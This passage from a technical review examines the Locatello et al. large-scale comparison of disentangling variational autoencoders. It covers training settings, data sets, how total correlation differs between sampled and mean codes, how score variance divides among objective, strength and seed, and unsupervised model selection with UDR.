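| Beta-TCVAE | $\beta$ | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| DIP-VAE-I | $\lambda_{od}$ | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 10 |
| DIP-VAE-II | $\lambda_{od}$ | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 and 500 |

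The remaining weights stayed fixed. AnnealedVAE used $\gamma=1000$ and reached its final capacity after 100,000 steps. The diagonal weight $\lambda_d$ was $10\lambda_{od}$ in DIP-VAE-I and equal to $\lambda_{od}$ in DIP-VAE-II.

Training one model for each combination of six objectives, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds gives 1,800 models per data set, or 12,600 for seven data sets and 14,400 for eight. Google's announcement of the study, *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019), gives the seven-data-set total as 12,800. But the accompanying software library, *disentanglement_lib* (Bachem and Locatello, 2019), numbers the runs from 0 to 12,599, which is 12,600 runs in total.

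Two of the 36 settings are the same model, because beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE both reduce to the ordinary VAE at $\beta=1$. Each data set therefore has 100 runs of the ordinary VAE under two names.

### The data sets

All the images are 64 by 64 pixels, with values between 0 and 1.

| Data set | Images | Known factors |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on black | Shape, size, orientation, two position coordinates |
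| Color-dSprites | The same shapes in a random colour | As for dSprites |
| Noisy-dSprites | White shapes on random noise | As for dSprites |
| Scream-dSprites | Shapes on a random patch of Munch's painting *The Scream* | As for dSprites |
| Cars3D | Rendered cars | Car model, two viewing angles |
| SmallNORB | Grey photographs of toys | Category, two viewing angles, lighting |
| 3D Shapes | A rendered object in a room | Object shape and size, viewing angle, three colours |
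| MPI3D (2020 only) | Photographs of a robot arm holding an object | Object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, two arm angles |

Locatello and colleagues made the three dSprites variants themselves. For Color-dSprites, they multiplied each colour channel by a random number between 0.5 and 1. For Noisy-dSprites, they gave every image a new background of uniform noise. For Scream-dSprites, they cut a random patch from the painting, shifted its colours at random, and drew the shape by inverting the colours of the pixels it covered. In all three, they generated this extra variation anew each time they sampled an image. They did not count it as a factor when computing the scores, so a latent dimension that records the shape's colour adds nothing to a model's score.

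Half of the eight data sets share the dSprites shapes and factors, so the collection is less varied than eight unrelated sets would be. Locatello and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only images, mostly synthetic ones. Every set has a few discrete factors that vary independently and uniformly, with no hidden variable that influences several of them at once, so the data suit objectives that reward independence.

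### The shared network and training

The encoder is a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image. Each of its four convolutional layers halves the width and height of its input, and the decoder reverses the process.

| Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 image, one or three channels | Code with 10 dimensions |
| 4 × 4 filters, 32 channels, stride 2 | Fully connected, 256 units |
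| 4 × 4 filters, 32 channels, stride 2 | Fully connected, 4 × 4 × 64 units |
| 4 × 4 filters, 64 channels, stride 2 | 4 × 4 upsampling filters, 64 channels, stride 2 |
| 4 × 4 filters, 64 channels, stride 2 | 4 × 4 upsampling filters, 32 channels, stride 2 |
| Fully connected, 256 units | 4 × 4 upsampling filters, 32 channels, stride 2 |
| 10 means and 10 log-variances | 4 × 4 upsampling filters, one or three channels, stride 2 |

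Every hidden layer uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The decoder is Bernoulli, meaning it uses the log-probability formula for black-and-white pixels given at the start. For grey and coloured images, the pixel values replace the zeros and ones. The formula is still highest when the decoder's output equals the pixel value, but it no longer gives a true probability of the image.

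The models train for 300,000 steps with batches of 64 images. The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. It uses a learning rate of 0.0001, decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, and an epsilon of $10^{-8}$. FactorVAE's discriminator keeps its original six-layer design and trains with the same batch size and learning rate, but with decay rates of 0.5 and 0.9.

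The "same architecture" refers to the encoder and decoder, which together have about 0.76 million parameters for single-channel images. FactorVAE also has a discriminator with about 5 million parameters, but uses it only in training, so its latent code comes from an encoder of the same size as the others.

After training, Locatello and colleagues used the mean code as the representation. They computed six disentanglement scores in 2019 and added IRS in 2020. They treated all factors as discrete, even those such as position, and so used classifiers in SAP and DCI.

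### Settings chosen in advance

Locatello and colleagues fixed the whole set-up before running it. They wanted the regularisation strengths to cover a range wide enough to be useful in different settings, without concentrating on values known to suit a particular data set. They based their choice partly on the literature, including the values recommended in the original papers.

They also decided not to add regularisation strengths after seeing the scores, because trying extra values for a method that had done badly would have given it more chances to produce a good result and biased the comparison. The rule also fits their question, since the objectives are meant for data without labels, and choosing a strength by its disentanglement score requires the true factors. They acknowledge that some objectives might have done better with other values.

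Locatello and colleagues drew images for both training and scoring from the same known distribution, without separate training and test sets. They reasoned that they could ignore overfitting because they could sample from that distribution at will. Kumar and colleagues had earlier held out 10% of CelebA and 20% of the chair models for testing.

Training runs for 300,000 steps of 64 images each, or 19.2 million images in total. On Noisy-dSprites, practically all of them are new because the background changes each time. The complete dSprites set has only 737,280 images, so training uses each one about 26 times. Cars3D has 17,568 images, and training uses each about 1,100 times. The scores therefore describe codes for familiar images. They cannot show whether a model would separate the factors in a combination that was absent from training, such as a known car from a new angle.

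### A batch size that suits some objectives better

The largest departure from the original methods was the batch size. Locatello and colleagues used batches of 64 images for every objective, far smaller than in the original DIP-VAE and beta-TCVAE experiments. They argue that the comparison is fair only if every objective uses the same settings, since otherwise a better score might come from the batch size rather than the objective.

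But beta-TCVAE's estimate of its penalty depends on batch size, and a smaller batch moves that penalty closer to beta-VAE's. Locatello and colleagues respond that Chen and colleagues reported no significant effect of this bias on performance, even in small batches. That test used only the 3D faces, which are not among the eight data sets, so it does not show whether beta-TCVAE would have done better on the eight with batches of 2,048.

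For DIP-VAE, the smaller batch adds only a modest error, though Locatello and colleagues offer no separate evidence for this. Their DIP-VAE-II also omitted the penalty on third moments, so its objective on dSprites was simpler than the one used for the published scores.

The common settings are close to those Kim and Mnih used for FactorVAE on dSprites. The convolutional layers, number of latent dimensions, batch size, learning rates and number of steps are the same, and the encoder and decoder each differ only in the width of one fully connected layer. FactorVAE therefore ran almost as designed on dSprites, while beta-TCVAE ran with a different kind of network from its original one and a batch size 1/32 of the original.

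FactorVAE did not have the same advantage elsewhere. On 3D Shapes, Kim and Mnih had lowered the discriminator's learning rate to 0.00001, used six latent dimensions and trained for at least 500,000 steps. The common protocol used a discriminator learning rate ten times higher, ten latent dimensions and 300,000 training steps.

### Strengths that do not match across objectives

FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE have the same ideal objective when $\gamma=\beta-1$, but the comparison never gives them the same extra weight on total correlation. For beta-TCVAE, this weight is $\beta-1$ and takes the values 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. For FactorVAE, it is $\gamma$ and ranges from 10 to 100. Any difference in their scores could therefore come from how each method estimates total correlation or from the weight on it.

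Choosing different ranges was reasonable because each includes the value that had worked best for its method, and because the discriminator's underestimate means that equal weights may not produce equal pressure. Locatello and colleagues warn against comparing different objectives at nominally the same strength, and say that their plots can show only the effect of increasing the strength within one objective. Testing both methods at a few shared weights, such as 5 and 10, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

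Some ranges also exclude values that had done well in earlier work. Kumar and colleagues' two best SAP scores in the dSprites table above came at $\beta=60$ and $\lambda_{od}=500$, but the comparison only goes up to 16 and 50. Kim and Mnih's best average score for beta-VAE on 3D Shapes came at $\beta=24$, also above the limit of 16.

The comparison used the same values of beta on every data set, but a given value regularises the model less strongly on colour images than on dSprites. A colour image has three times as many pixel values, so the reconstruction loss sums three times as many terms. Under the normalisation that Higgins and colleagues proposed, $\beta=16$ on colour images corresponds to about $\beta=5.3$ on dSprites. The comparison therefore covered an effectively narrower range of beta on the colour data sets.

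Two of the AnnealedVAE capacities, 5 and 10 nats, are too small to encode all five dSprites factors, and they account for 100 of the objective's 300 runs on that data set. Any statistic that pools all the strengths of an objective therefore depends on which six values were chosen, as well as on the objective.

### One network and ten dimensions

Locatello and colleagues kept the network architecture fixed to separate the effects of the objective and its regularisation strength from other inductive biases. They chose what they considered the standard design in the field, and say they did not test fully connected networks, skip connections, other activation functions or reconstruction losses, or different numbers of layers. They also did not vary the optimiser, batch size or number of latent dimensions.

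This makes the differences between objectives easier to interpret, but only for this one network. FactorVAE and beta-VAE had already produced conflicting results on dSprites with fully connected and convolutional networks, which suggested that the network might affect the ranking.

The fixed code size of ten dimensions also affects the objectives differently. Every data set has fewer than ten known factors, and Cars3D has only three. The spare dimensions put DIP-VAE-I at a disadvantage because it penalises unused dimensions. A code with as many dimensions as factors would have tested DIP-VAE-I more fairly, but would have required knowing the number of factors in advance.

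### The released code and models

Locatello and colleagues implemented all the methods and scores from scratch because few official implementations existed. They released the code as disentanglement_lib, which is written in Python and uses TensorFlow. A single command with a run number trains the corresponding model, extracts its mean code, computes the scores and saves the settings with the results.

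Repeating the 2019 study takes about 2.52 years of computing on one NVIDIA P100 graphics processor, or roughly an hour and three quarters per model. The 2020 version takes 2.92 years. Researchers can test a new score without training anything by using 10,800 publicly released models, which come with their codes and scores. These are all the models from the 2019 study except the 1,800 trained on 3D Shapes, a dataset that was not public at the time.

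Bachem and Locatello later added code for studies of abstract reasoning, fairness and learning with a few labels, and the organisers of a disentanglement competition at the 2019 NeurIPS conference also used the library. Development appears to have stopped after the last recorded change to the code in May 2021, and 21 reported issues were still open in March 2025. According to the project page, Google does not officially support the library.

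No single library has replaced it, but two developers have written PyTorch alternatives. *pytorch-disentanglement-lib*, by koukyo1994, reimplements the original library, including some of its weakly supervised methods. *disent*, by nmichlo, is a modular framework inspired by the original, with its own methods, scores and data sets, but its last recorded change dates from March 2023. Pythae, a general PyTorch library for autoencoders, includes beta-TCVAE with a separate weight for each of the three parts of the KL term.

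## What the comparison found about independence, objective, strength and seed

Locatello and colleagues tested whether the penalties made the dimensions of a code independent, and how much the disentanglement scores depended on the objective, its strength and the random seed. Stronger penalties mostly reduced the correlation between dimensions of the sampled code, but often increased it in the mean code, which people use as the representation. No objective consistently scored best, and two runs that differed only in their seed could score very differently.

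### Measuring total correlation with a fitted Gaussian

Comparing the two kinds of code requires an estimate of total correlation that works for both. FactorVAE's discriminator gives values that are too low and depend on how well it has trained. Beta-TCVAE's estimator uses the encoder's density, which a mean code lacks because it is a single point for each image. Locatello and colleagues therefore encoded 10,000 images, computed the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the codes, and took the total correlation of a Gaussian distribution with that covariance:

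$$\mathrm{TC}_G=\tfrac12\Big(\sum_j\log\Sigma_{jj}-\log\det\Sigma\Big).$$

For two dimensions with correlation $\rho$, this equals $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats, 0.9 gives 0.83, and a perfect correlation gives infinity.

The formula detects only correlation, so a high value is a strong sign of dependence, but a low value does not prove independence. For example, the four-point code described earlier has a true total correlation of 0.693 nats but a fitted-Gaussian value of zero. The formula also resembles the penalty in DIP-VAE-I, so it favours that objective. Because the formula ignores scale, shrinking one dimension to a hundredth of its size does not change the value.

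### Sampled codes and mean codes moved apart

The table shows how the median over 50 seeds changed as the penalty became stronger. For AnnealedVAE, a stronger penalty means a lower final capacity.

| Objective | Total correlation of sampled codes | Total correlation of mean codes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | Fell on every data set | Rose substantially |
| Beta-TCVAE | Fell on every data set | Rose substantially |
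| FactorVAE | Low except on SmallNORB, with no clear fall | Rose, but less steeply |
| DIP-VAE-I | Low, though slightly above the ordinary VAE on SmallNORB | Low throughout |
| DIP-VAE-II | Low, with a slight fall | Low on some data sets, such as 3D Shapes, but not on dSprites or MPI3D |
| AnnealedVAE | Fell except on Scream-dSprites | Very high overall |

The ordinary VAE had the highest total correlation in its sampled codes on every data set except SmallNORB, so the penalties mostly worked as intended. FactorVAE's curve may be flat because most of the reduction happens at weights below 10, the smallest it was tested with. That weight was already above the largest extra weight that beta-TCVAE received.

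Locatello and colleagues also sorted the values of each dimension into bins and averaged the mutual information over all pairs of dimensions, a measure that can detect dependence without correlation. The pattern was largely the same, except that DIP-VAE-I's mutual information rose with strength in both kinds of code. The researchers had expected this rise because DIP-VAE-I forces every mean to have a variance of 1. The rise also fits the earlier example in which one dimension encodes $s$ and another $s^2$, which are uncorrelated but dependent.

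### How a nearly unused dimension creates the gap

Suppose the mean of dimension 1 has variance 0.9 and its noise has variance 0.1. The mean of dimension 2 is a scaled-down copy of the first, with variance 0.01, and its noise has variance 0.99. Both sampled dimensions have a total variance of 1. Their covariance comes entirely from the means and equals $\sqrt{0.9\times0.01}=0.095$, so their total correlation is

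$$-\tfrac12\log(1-0.095^2)=0.0045\text{ nats}.$$

The mean codes, however, have a correlation of 1 and an infinite total correlation. In a trained network the copy would not be perfect. If the means had a correlation of 0.9, the total correlation would be 0.0037 nats for the sampled codes and 0.83 nats for the mean codes.

In general, if $r_j$ is the share of dimension $j$'s variance that comes from its mean, then

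$$\rho_{\text{sampled}}^2=r_1\,r_2\,\rho_{\text{mean}}^2.$$

A dimension that is mostly noise has a tiny $r_j$, which hides almost any correlation between the means.

Training puts little pressure on the model to remove such a copy, because the copy adds little to the loss compared with reconstruction errors on dSprites, which are in the tens of nats. With $\beta=10$, beta-TCVAE's extra weight of 9 on total correlation adds 0.04 nats to the loss. In beta-VAE, dimension 2 contributes 0.005 nats to the KL term, which adds 0.08 nats to the loss at $\beta=16$.

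This also explains why stronger penalties can raise the total correlation of mean codes. As beta grows, more dimensions improve reconstruction too little to offset their penalty, and their posteriors move towards the prior. The mean of each such dimension still varies slightly, and nothing forces that variation to be uncorrelated with the other dimensions. The total correlation of the fitted Gaussian doesn't depend on scale, so this small variation affects it as much as a large one would.

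DIP-VAE-I avoids the problem through its diagonal term. Its off-diagonal penalty on the copy is only $2\times0.095^2=0.018$ before weighting, the same as in DIP-VAE-II. But DIP-VAE-I also requires each mean to have a variance near 1. The variance of dimension 2's mean is 0.99 too low, which adds 0.98 to the diagonal penalty, so it cannot shrink toward 0. Once both means have a variance of 1, a perfect correlation between them adds 2 to the off-diagonal penalty instead of 0.018.

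### Active and passive dimensions

Bonheme and Grzes (2021), in *Be More Active!*, tested whether nearly unused dimensions account for the gap in real models. They analysed 9,000 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released, covering six data sets and every objective except DIP-VAE-I. They sorted the dimensions of each model by the variance of the encoder's noise:

- An active dimension has noise variance close to 0 for all images, so its sampled and mean values nearly coincide.
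- A passive dimension has noise variance close to 1 for all images, and the decoder ignores it.
- A mixed dimension is active for some images and passive for others.

"Close" meant that the average noise variance lay within 0.1 of the target and varied by no more than 0.1 across images.

Passive dimensions caused most of the gap. For beta-TCVAE on Noisy-dSprites, the total correlation of the mean codes reached about 2 nats at high strengths. When Bonheme and Grzes removed the passive dimensions, the total correlation stayed below about 0.04 and was similar to that of the sampled codes. Mixed dimensions had only a small effect. Most objectives had almost no passive dimensions at the lowest strength and more as the strength increased. AnnealedVAE had many at every capacity on most data sets, and their correlation with other dimensions seemed to grow with capacity.

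The passive means varied only slightly, but they still carried information about the factors. On dSprites, a logistic regression could predict factor values from them better than chance, and its accuracy improved as beta increased. With sampled values from the same dimensions, it did no better than chance. The calculation above would suggest this, since the sampling noise is much larger than the signal in the means.

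To see where the correlation came from, Bonheme and Grzes saved a beta-VAE every 1,000 steps of its 300,000-step training. The correlations of the passive dimensions changed a lot and were often high, while those between active dimensions stayed very low. Training keeps a passive mean close to zero but does nothing to decorrelate it. They suspect the correlation is a by-product of how the network trains.

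Locatello and colleagues were right that uncorrelated sampled codes do not guarantee uncorrelated mean codes, but Bonheme and Grzes narrowed this finding considerably. In the models they examined, the dimensions that the decoder used were about as uncorrelated in the mean codes as in the sampled codes. They recommend removing passive dimensions, which the decoder does not use, before giving mean codes to an algorithm that is sensitive to correlated inputs.

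Passive dimensions could also distort some disentanglement scores. If the bins used for MIG fit the range of each dimension, a passive dimension whose mean is a faint copy of an active dimension's mean is exactly as informative as the original, and the gap for that factor drops to zero. With sampled codes, noise would hide the copy and the gap would remain. The version of the FactorVAE score that Locatello and colleagues used avoids this by leaving out dimensions with variance below 0.05.

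### Overlapping scores

Low correlation was only a means to better disentanglement, so the disentanglement scores matter more. Locatello and colleagues plotted the scores of all 300 runs of each objective for every data set and metric, and the ranges overlapped heavily. Some objectives reached higher maximum scores on particular data sets, but none was consistently better than the rest. DIP-VAE-I had consistently lower IRS values but was comparable to the others on the remaining metrics.

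Runs with identical settings also differed widely. On Cars3D, a good run at a poor regularisation strength often beat a bad run at a good one. IRS was again an exception on some data sets, where it correlated more closely with the strength.

### Dividing up the variance

To measure this, Locatello and colleagues fitted two regressions for each combination of data set and score. The first predicts a run's score from its objective alone, so the prediction is the average score of that objective's 300 runs. The second uses both the objective and the strength, and predicts the average of the 50 runs that share them. The variance left over after the second regression is the spread between seeds.

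On average, the objective explained 37% of the variance, and adding strength raised this to 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed and any noise in calculating the scores, though that noise is small with 10,000 images.

In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues wrote that the objective could explain "only 37%" of the variance, and took this to mean that it seemed to matter less than the strength and the seed. Strength and seed together do explain more, at 63%, but strength alone explains 15 percentage points less than the objective, and the seed alone explains only four points more.

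The choice of objective can explain 37% of the variance in scores even when the objectives' score ranges overlap heavily. If scores are normally distributed and two objectives' averages differ by a typical amount, a random run of the better objective would beat a random run of the worse one about 78% of the time. Choosing the better objective improves the odds, but a single run of it can easily score lower than a run of the worse one.

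### Large differences between data sets

The averages combine very different cases. In the 2019 results, the objective explained 1% of the variance in the BetaVAE score on Cars3D and 89% on Scream-dSprites. Under the same normal assumption, the better of two typical objectives would score higher 54% of the time on Cars3D and more than 99% of the time on Scream-dSprites.

The next table gives the published percentages for each data set, averaged over the six scores. Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

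| Data set | Objective | Strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| All seven | 37% | 22% | 41% |

Scream-dSprites and SmallNORB considerably raise the average share of variance explained by the objective. On the other five data sets, the objective explains 26% of the variance, strength 24% and the seed 50%. Scream-dSprites and SmallNORB were also among the hardest to reconstruct. Locatello and colleagues found that models lost the shape on Scream-dSprites, and that SmallNORB seemed the most challenging data set.

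The objective can explain a large share of the variance in scores even if only one of the six objectives differs from the rest. If five had the same average score and the sixth averaged three within-objective standard deviations lower, the objective would explain 56% of the variance, even though choosing among the five would make no difference to the average score. Something like this may have happened on Scream-dSprites, where AnnealedVAE performed poorly.

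The shares of variance explained also depend on the score. For DCI Disentanglement, the objective explains 40% on average, strength 33% and the seed 27%. For SAP, the figures are 30%, 19% and 51%. The seed would therefore seem to matter least if DCI Disentanglement, whose formula Locatello and colleagues later recommended, were the only score used.

The 2020 paper repeats the figures of 37% for the objective and 59% for objective and strength together, but the averages in its detailed table are about 43% and 64%. That leaves 36% for the seed, less than the objective's share. The 2020 version added MPI3D and IRS, and IRS causes most of the change because the objective alone explains about 70% of the variance in IRS scores. Without IRS, the averages are 38% and 60%.

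### What the shares depend on

Each share of variance depends on the set of runs as well as the methods. If narrower ranges of strength had halved the variance due to strength and changed nothing else, the objective's share would have risen from 37% to 42% and the seed's from 41% to 46%. Wider ranges would have lowered both shares. AnnealedVAE's two lowest capacities are too small for dSprites, so they increase the spread of its scores there and lower its average.

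The ordinary VAE makes up one sixth of the runs of both beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, which brings their averages closer together.

The regression also compares objectives by their average score over all six strengths, although a user would want to use each objective at its best strength. Suppose objective A scores 0.8 at one strength and 0.2 at another, while objective B scores 0.5 at both. Their averages are equal, so the objective explains none of the variance, but A at its better strength scores 0.3 higher than B. A user could benefit from this only if they could find that strength without labels.

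Finally, a percentage of variance does not measure how large the differences between scores are. The seed could account for 96% of the variance in scores that all lie within one point of each other, and then it would hardly matter which run a user picked.

### Which conclusion survives

Locatello and colleagues stated their conclusion in several ways, some better supported by the evidence than others. In a plot caption in the 2019 paper, they concluded that "hyperparameters matter more than the model choice". If "hyperparameters" means the strength alone, their table contradicts this, because the objective explains more of the variance than strength does in 29 of the 42 combinations of data set and score. They added the random seed in the 2020 version of that caption.

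The claim in that version's list of contributions that seeds and hyperparameters "seem to matter more than the model choice" is true of the two combined, at least on average and for these ranges of strength. The claim that no objective is consistently best also holds, and does not depend on how the variance is divided. The warning about seeds holds too, because a comparison based on one run per method could easily rank the methods wrongly.

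The objective explains more than half the variance on two of the seven data sets, and about as much as the seed overall, so the results do not support the stronger claim that it hardly matters. But the best objective changes with the data set and the score, so a user cannot work out which one to pick just from knowing that the choice matters.

### The claims of 2018

Kim and Mnih claimed that FactorVAE offered a better trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction than beta-VAE and was more robust to the number of training steps. Chen and colleagues presented beta-TCVAE as a "refinement and plug-in replacement" for beta-VAE. In the comparison, neither method was consistently better than beta-VAE when all three used the same network, batch size and number of seeds. This result counts against the earlier claims if they meant that penalising total correlation generally improves disentanglement.

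However, the comparison does not directly test the narrower claims. It ranks models by their disentanglement scores without matching their reconstruction errors, so a method that kept more detail in its reconstructions at the same score would not rank higher. All the models trained for 300,000 steps, so the claim about training length remains untested.

Kim and Mnih instead compared each method's average score over seeds on dSprites, using the best strength for each method, and reported an advantage for their own. A method can have this advantage even if the full ranges of scores overlap. The larger study challenges generalising from a gain on one or two data sets, measured by one score, to an overall ranking of methods.

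### Later comparisons

Smaller studies have also failed to find a stable order. In Xiao and Wang's experiments, FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE clearly beat beta-VAE only on dSprites. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) includes results for the two methods that penalise total correlation:

| Data set | FactorVAE score: FactorVAE / beta-TCVAE | DCI: FactorVAE / beta-TCVAE |
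|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.906 ± 0.052 / 0.855 ± 0.082 | 0.161 ± 0.019 / 0.140 ± 0.019 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.840 ± 0.066 / 0.873 ± 0.074 | 0.611 ± 0.082 / 0.613 ± 0.114 |
| MPI3D | 0.152 ± 0.025 / 0.179 ± 0.017 | 0.240 ± 0.051 / 0.237 ± 0.056 |

Which of the two methods scores higher depends on the data set, and most of the differences are no larger than one standard deviation. On MPI3D, which has seven factors, both FactorVAE scores are close to the 0.14 expected from guessing, while four other methods in the same table score between 0.37 and 0.46. Some of these baseline figures may come from earlier papers, so the table may not be an independent replication.

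*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports further evidence that seeds matter. On dSprites, beta-VAE's DCI scores ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, and DIP-VAE-II's from 0.096 to 0.314. The paper presents this as support for Locatello and colleagues. But FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE varied little between seeds, so the effect of the seed may depend on the objective. The 41% figure averages the spread over all six objectives, so it cannot show any such difference. Greater reliability would be an advantage even without a higher best score, and it would fit the 2018 results of Chen and colleagues, in which beta-TCVAE mainly improved the chance of a good run.

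Results may also vary less between seeds outside this family of models. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) starts from an image generator that was not trained for disentanglement, such as StyleGAN 2, and obtains a code from it in a second stage. The method's average MIG and Modularity scores matched or exceeded those of most VAE-based models in the Locatello study, often with less variation between seeds. The comparison is approximate because the researchers had to reconstruct some of the VAE results from published plots.

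## Choosing a model without labels

Training these objectives on unlabelled images produces many models and no obvious way to choose between them. The choice matters because the seed alone accounts for about 41% of the variance in disentanglement scores, but computing a score requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues argue that a good score for one regularisation strength and one seed is not enough, because it shows that a good model exists without helping anyone find it. They also advise against tuning by disentanglement score, since someone with enough labels to do this could train on them instead.

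### Rules of thumb and training quantities

The simplest strategy would be a rule for setting the regularisation strength. Locatello and colleagues plotted the median over 50 seeds against strength for every objective, data set and score, and found no rule that consistently gave the best results. Even with a perfect rule, the user would still have to choose among the 50 models trained with different seeds at that strength.

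The study tested whether four quantities computed during training could be used to rank individual models: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the total correlation of the sampled code. Some were correlated with disentanglement scores on some data sets, but there was no clear pattern. IRS was more closely related to these quantities than the other scores were, but it also agreed poorly with those scores.

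Part of the reason may be that all four quantities are the same for the aligned Gaussian code and its rotated copy in the earlier example.

### Borrowing settings from labelled data

The third strategy is to find a good objective and regularisation strength on a data set with known factors, such as dSprites, and use them on new data. Scores on dSprites closely tracked those on Color-dSprites, but scores on other pairs of data sets did not consistently track each other.

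Locatello and colleagues measured the benefit with 10,000 random trials. In each trial, they drew a seed, a data set and a score, and picked the best of the 36 combinations of objective and strength for that seed. They then compared the chosen combination with a randomly selected one on a new seed. The table shows how often the chosen combination scored at least as high.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
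|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Choosing at random would succeed slightly more than half the time, because ties count as successes. If the two models in a comparison share a seed, one random draw in 36 is the chosen model itself, and this tie raises the chance level to about 51.4%. The 52.7% in the bottom corner is barely better than that.

The 81.9% figure requires labels for the data set in question, so it does not involve any transfer. It shows that a combination that did well with one seed usually does well with another, although a random choice still beats it in 18% of trials. Switching to a different data set removes most of this advantage.

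The test probably underestimates how well transfer can work. It picks each combination of objective and strength from a single seed, whereas a user with a labelled data set could average over many seeds. It also pools similar data sets with unrelated ones. But better transfer would improve only the choice of combination, and the user would still not know which seeds had worked on the new data.

### Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking

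Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed choosing models that agree with one another. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

1. Train several seeds at each regularisation strength.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same strength but different seeds.
3. Measure how well the dimensions of the two codes in each pair match.
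4. Give each model the median of its pairwise results.

For the third step, UDR encodes the same images with both models and fits a lasso regression that predicts each dimension of one code from all the dimensions of the other. The absolute sizes of the weights form a table $R$, where $R_{ab}$ is the similarity between dimension $a$ of the first model and dimension $b$ of the second. Taking absolute values means that a dimension can match another that runs in the opposite direction. The result for the pair is

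$$\frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\left[\sum_b\frac{\max_a R_{ab}^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}}+\sum_a\frac{\max_b R_{ab}^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right].$$

The outer sums cover only informative dimensions, those with a KL term above 0.01 nats, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of such dimensions in the two models. Each fraction is 1 when a dimension perfectly matches one dimension of the other model and is unrelated to the rest.

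A few idealised pairs show what the formula rewards:

| Pair of models | Result |
|---|---|
| Both encode horizontal and vertical position, in a different order | 1 |
| One code is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other | 0.35 |
| Both codes mix the two positions in exactly the same way | 1 |
| One encodes the two positions, the other also encodes size | 0.8 |

UDR therefore assumes that disentangled codes resemble each other while entangled codes differ. Duan and colleagues base the first claim on a theoretical analysis of beta-VAE, according to which training keeps settling on the same axes for a given data set. The second has mainly empirical support, from studies in which networks trained on the same task developed different internal representations.

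Agreement between seeds does not get around the impossibility theorem, since it shows only which code the training method favours.

### How well UDR predicts the scores

Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, most of them from the Locatello study, covering all six objectives on dSprites, 3D Shapes and Cars3D. They compared its rankings with those of four supervised scores on dSprites and 3D Shapes and found an average rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they compared models across all regularisation strengths instead of within a single strength, though they used only 10 of the 50 seeds for this version because it required more computation. The supervised scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR correlated with them almost as strongly as they did with each other.

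If both measures were normally distributed, choosing the top model by a measure that has a correlation of 0.54 with the supervised score would give a little over half the improvement of choosing by that score directly. But 0.54 is an average, and the individual correlations vary widely. For beta-TCVAE, UDR's correlation with MIG was 0.40 on one data set and 0.81 on the other.

These correlations also cover models trained at different regularisation strengths, so they do not show how well UDR separates good seeds from bad ones at the same strength. The median makes that separation harder, because a disentangled run scores high only if at least half of the runs compared with it have learned much the same code. If only one run in 50 is disentangled, it agrees with none of the others and ranks low. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that UDR cannot find a lone good model. They recommend comparing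 runs within one strength to choose the strength, and across all strengths to choose an individual model.

The method requires training extra models, but not necessarily with 50 seeds. For beta-VAE on dSprites, the correlation between the method's score and the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45. Comparing each model with five others trained at the same regularisation strength requires at least six models per strength. For six strengths, that is at least 36 models, or about 63 hours of computing at the speed of the Locatello study.

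### When models agree on the wrong code

The formula does not penalise a group of models for leaving out the same factors. Duan and colleagues call this an explicitness bias and note that models that encode fewer factors often rank higher, because current methods tend to drop some factors and separate the rest more cleanly. They suggest comparing models with the same number of informative dimensions.

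Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) encountered this bias when they used UDR to guide training in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*. They trained 56 groups of five beta-TCVAE models, repeatedly replaced the worst groups with copies of the best, and slightly changed the copies' settings. The surviving models consistently separated the factors that change the most pixels and ignored the rest. One such model had a UDR of 0.899 but a MIG of only 0.198 and a DCI Disentanglement of 0.210.

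They then used this behaviour by treating the dimensions that the models agreed on as labels, selecting images in which those dimensions hardly varied, and training again on those images. On dSprites, the first round found the two position coordinates, the second found size, and the third found orientation and shape. They trained a final model on the labels from all the rounds. Its average MIG and DCI Disentanglement on dSprites and 3D Shapes were higher than those of the six standard objectives and varied less. But it came from a search over hundreds of networks, and the final dSprites model shown in the paper still encoded only position and size.

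Models can also agree on a code that recovers the factors badly. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) uses UDR to set the strength of a method that learns which factors influence one another over time. UDR tracked how well models recovered the factors on all but one data set, where strongly regularised models agreed closely but recovered the factors poorly. The researchers excluded settings with too few learned connections before applying UDR, so they did not choose by agreement alone.

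The premise can also fail in the opposite way, when two reasonable codes differ. One run might encode colour as hue and saturation and another as amounts of red, green and blue, and UDR would score both lower because of the difference.

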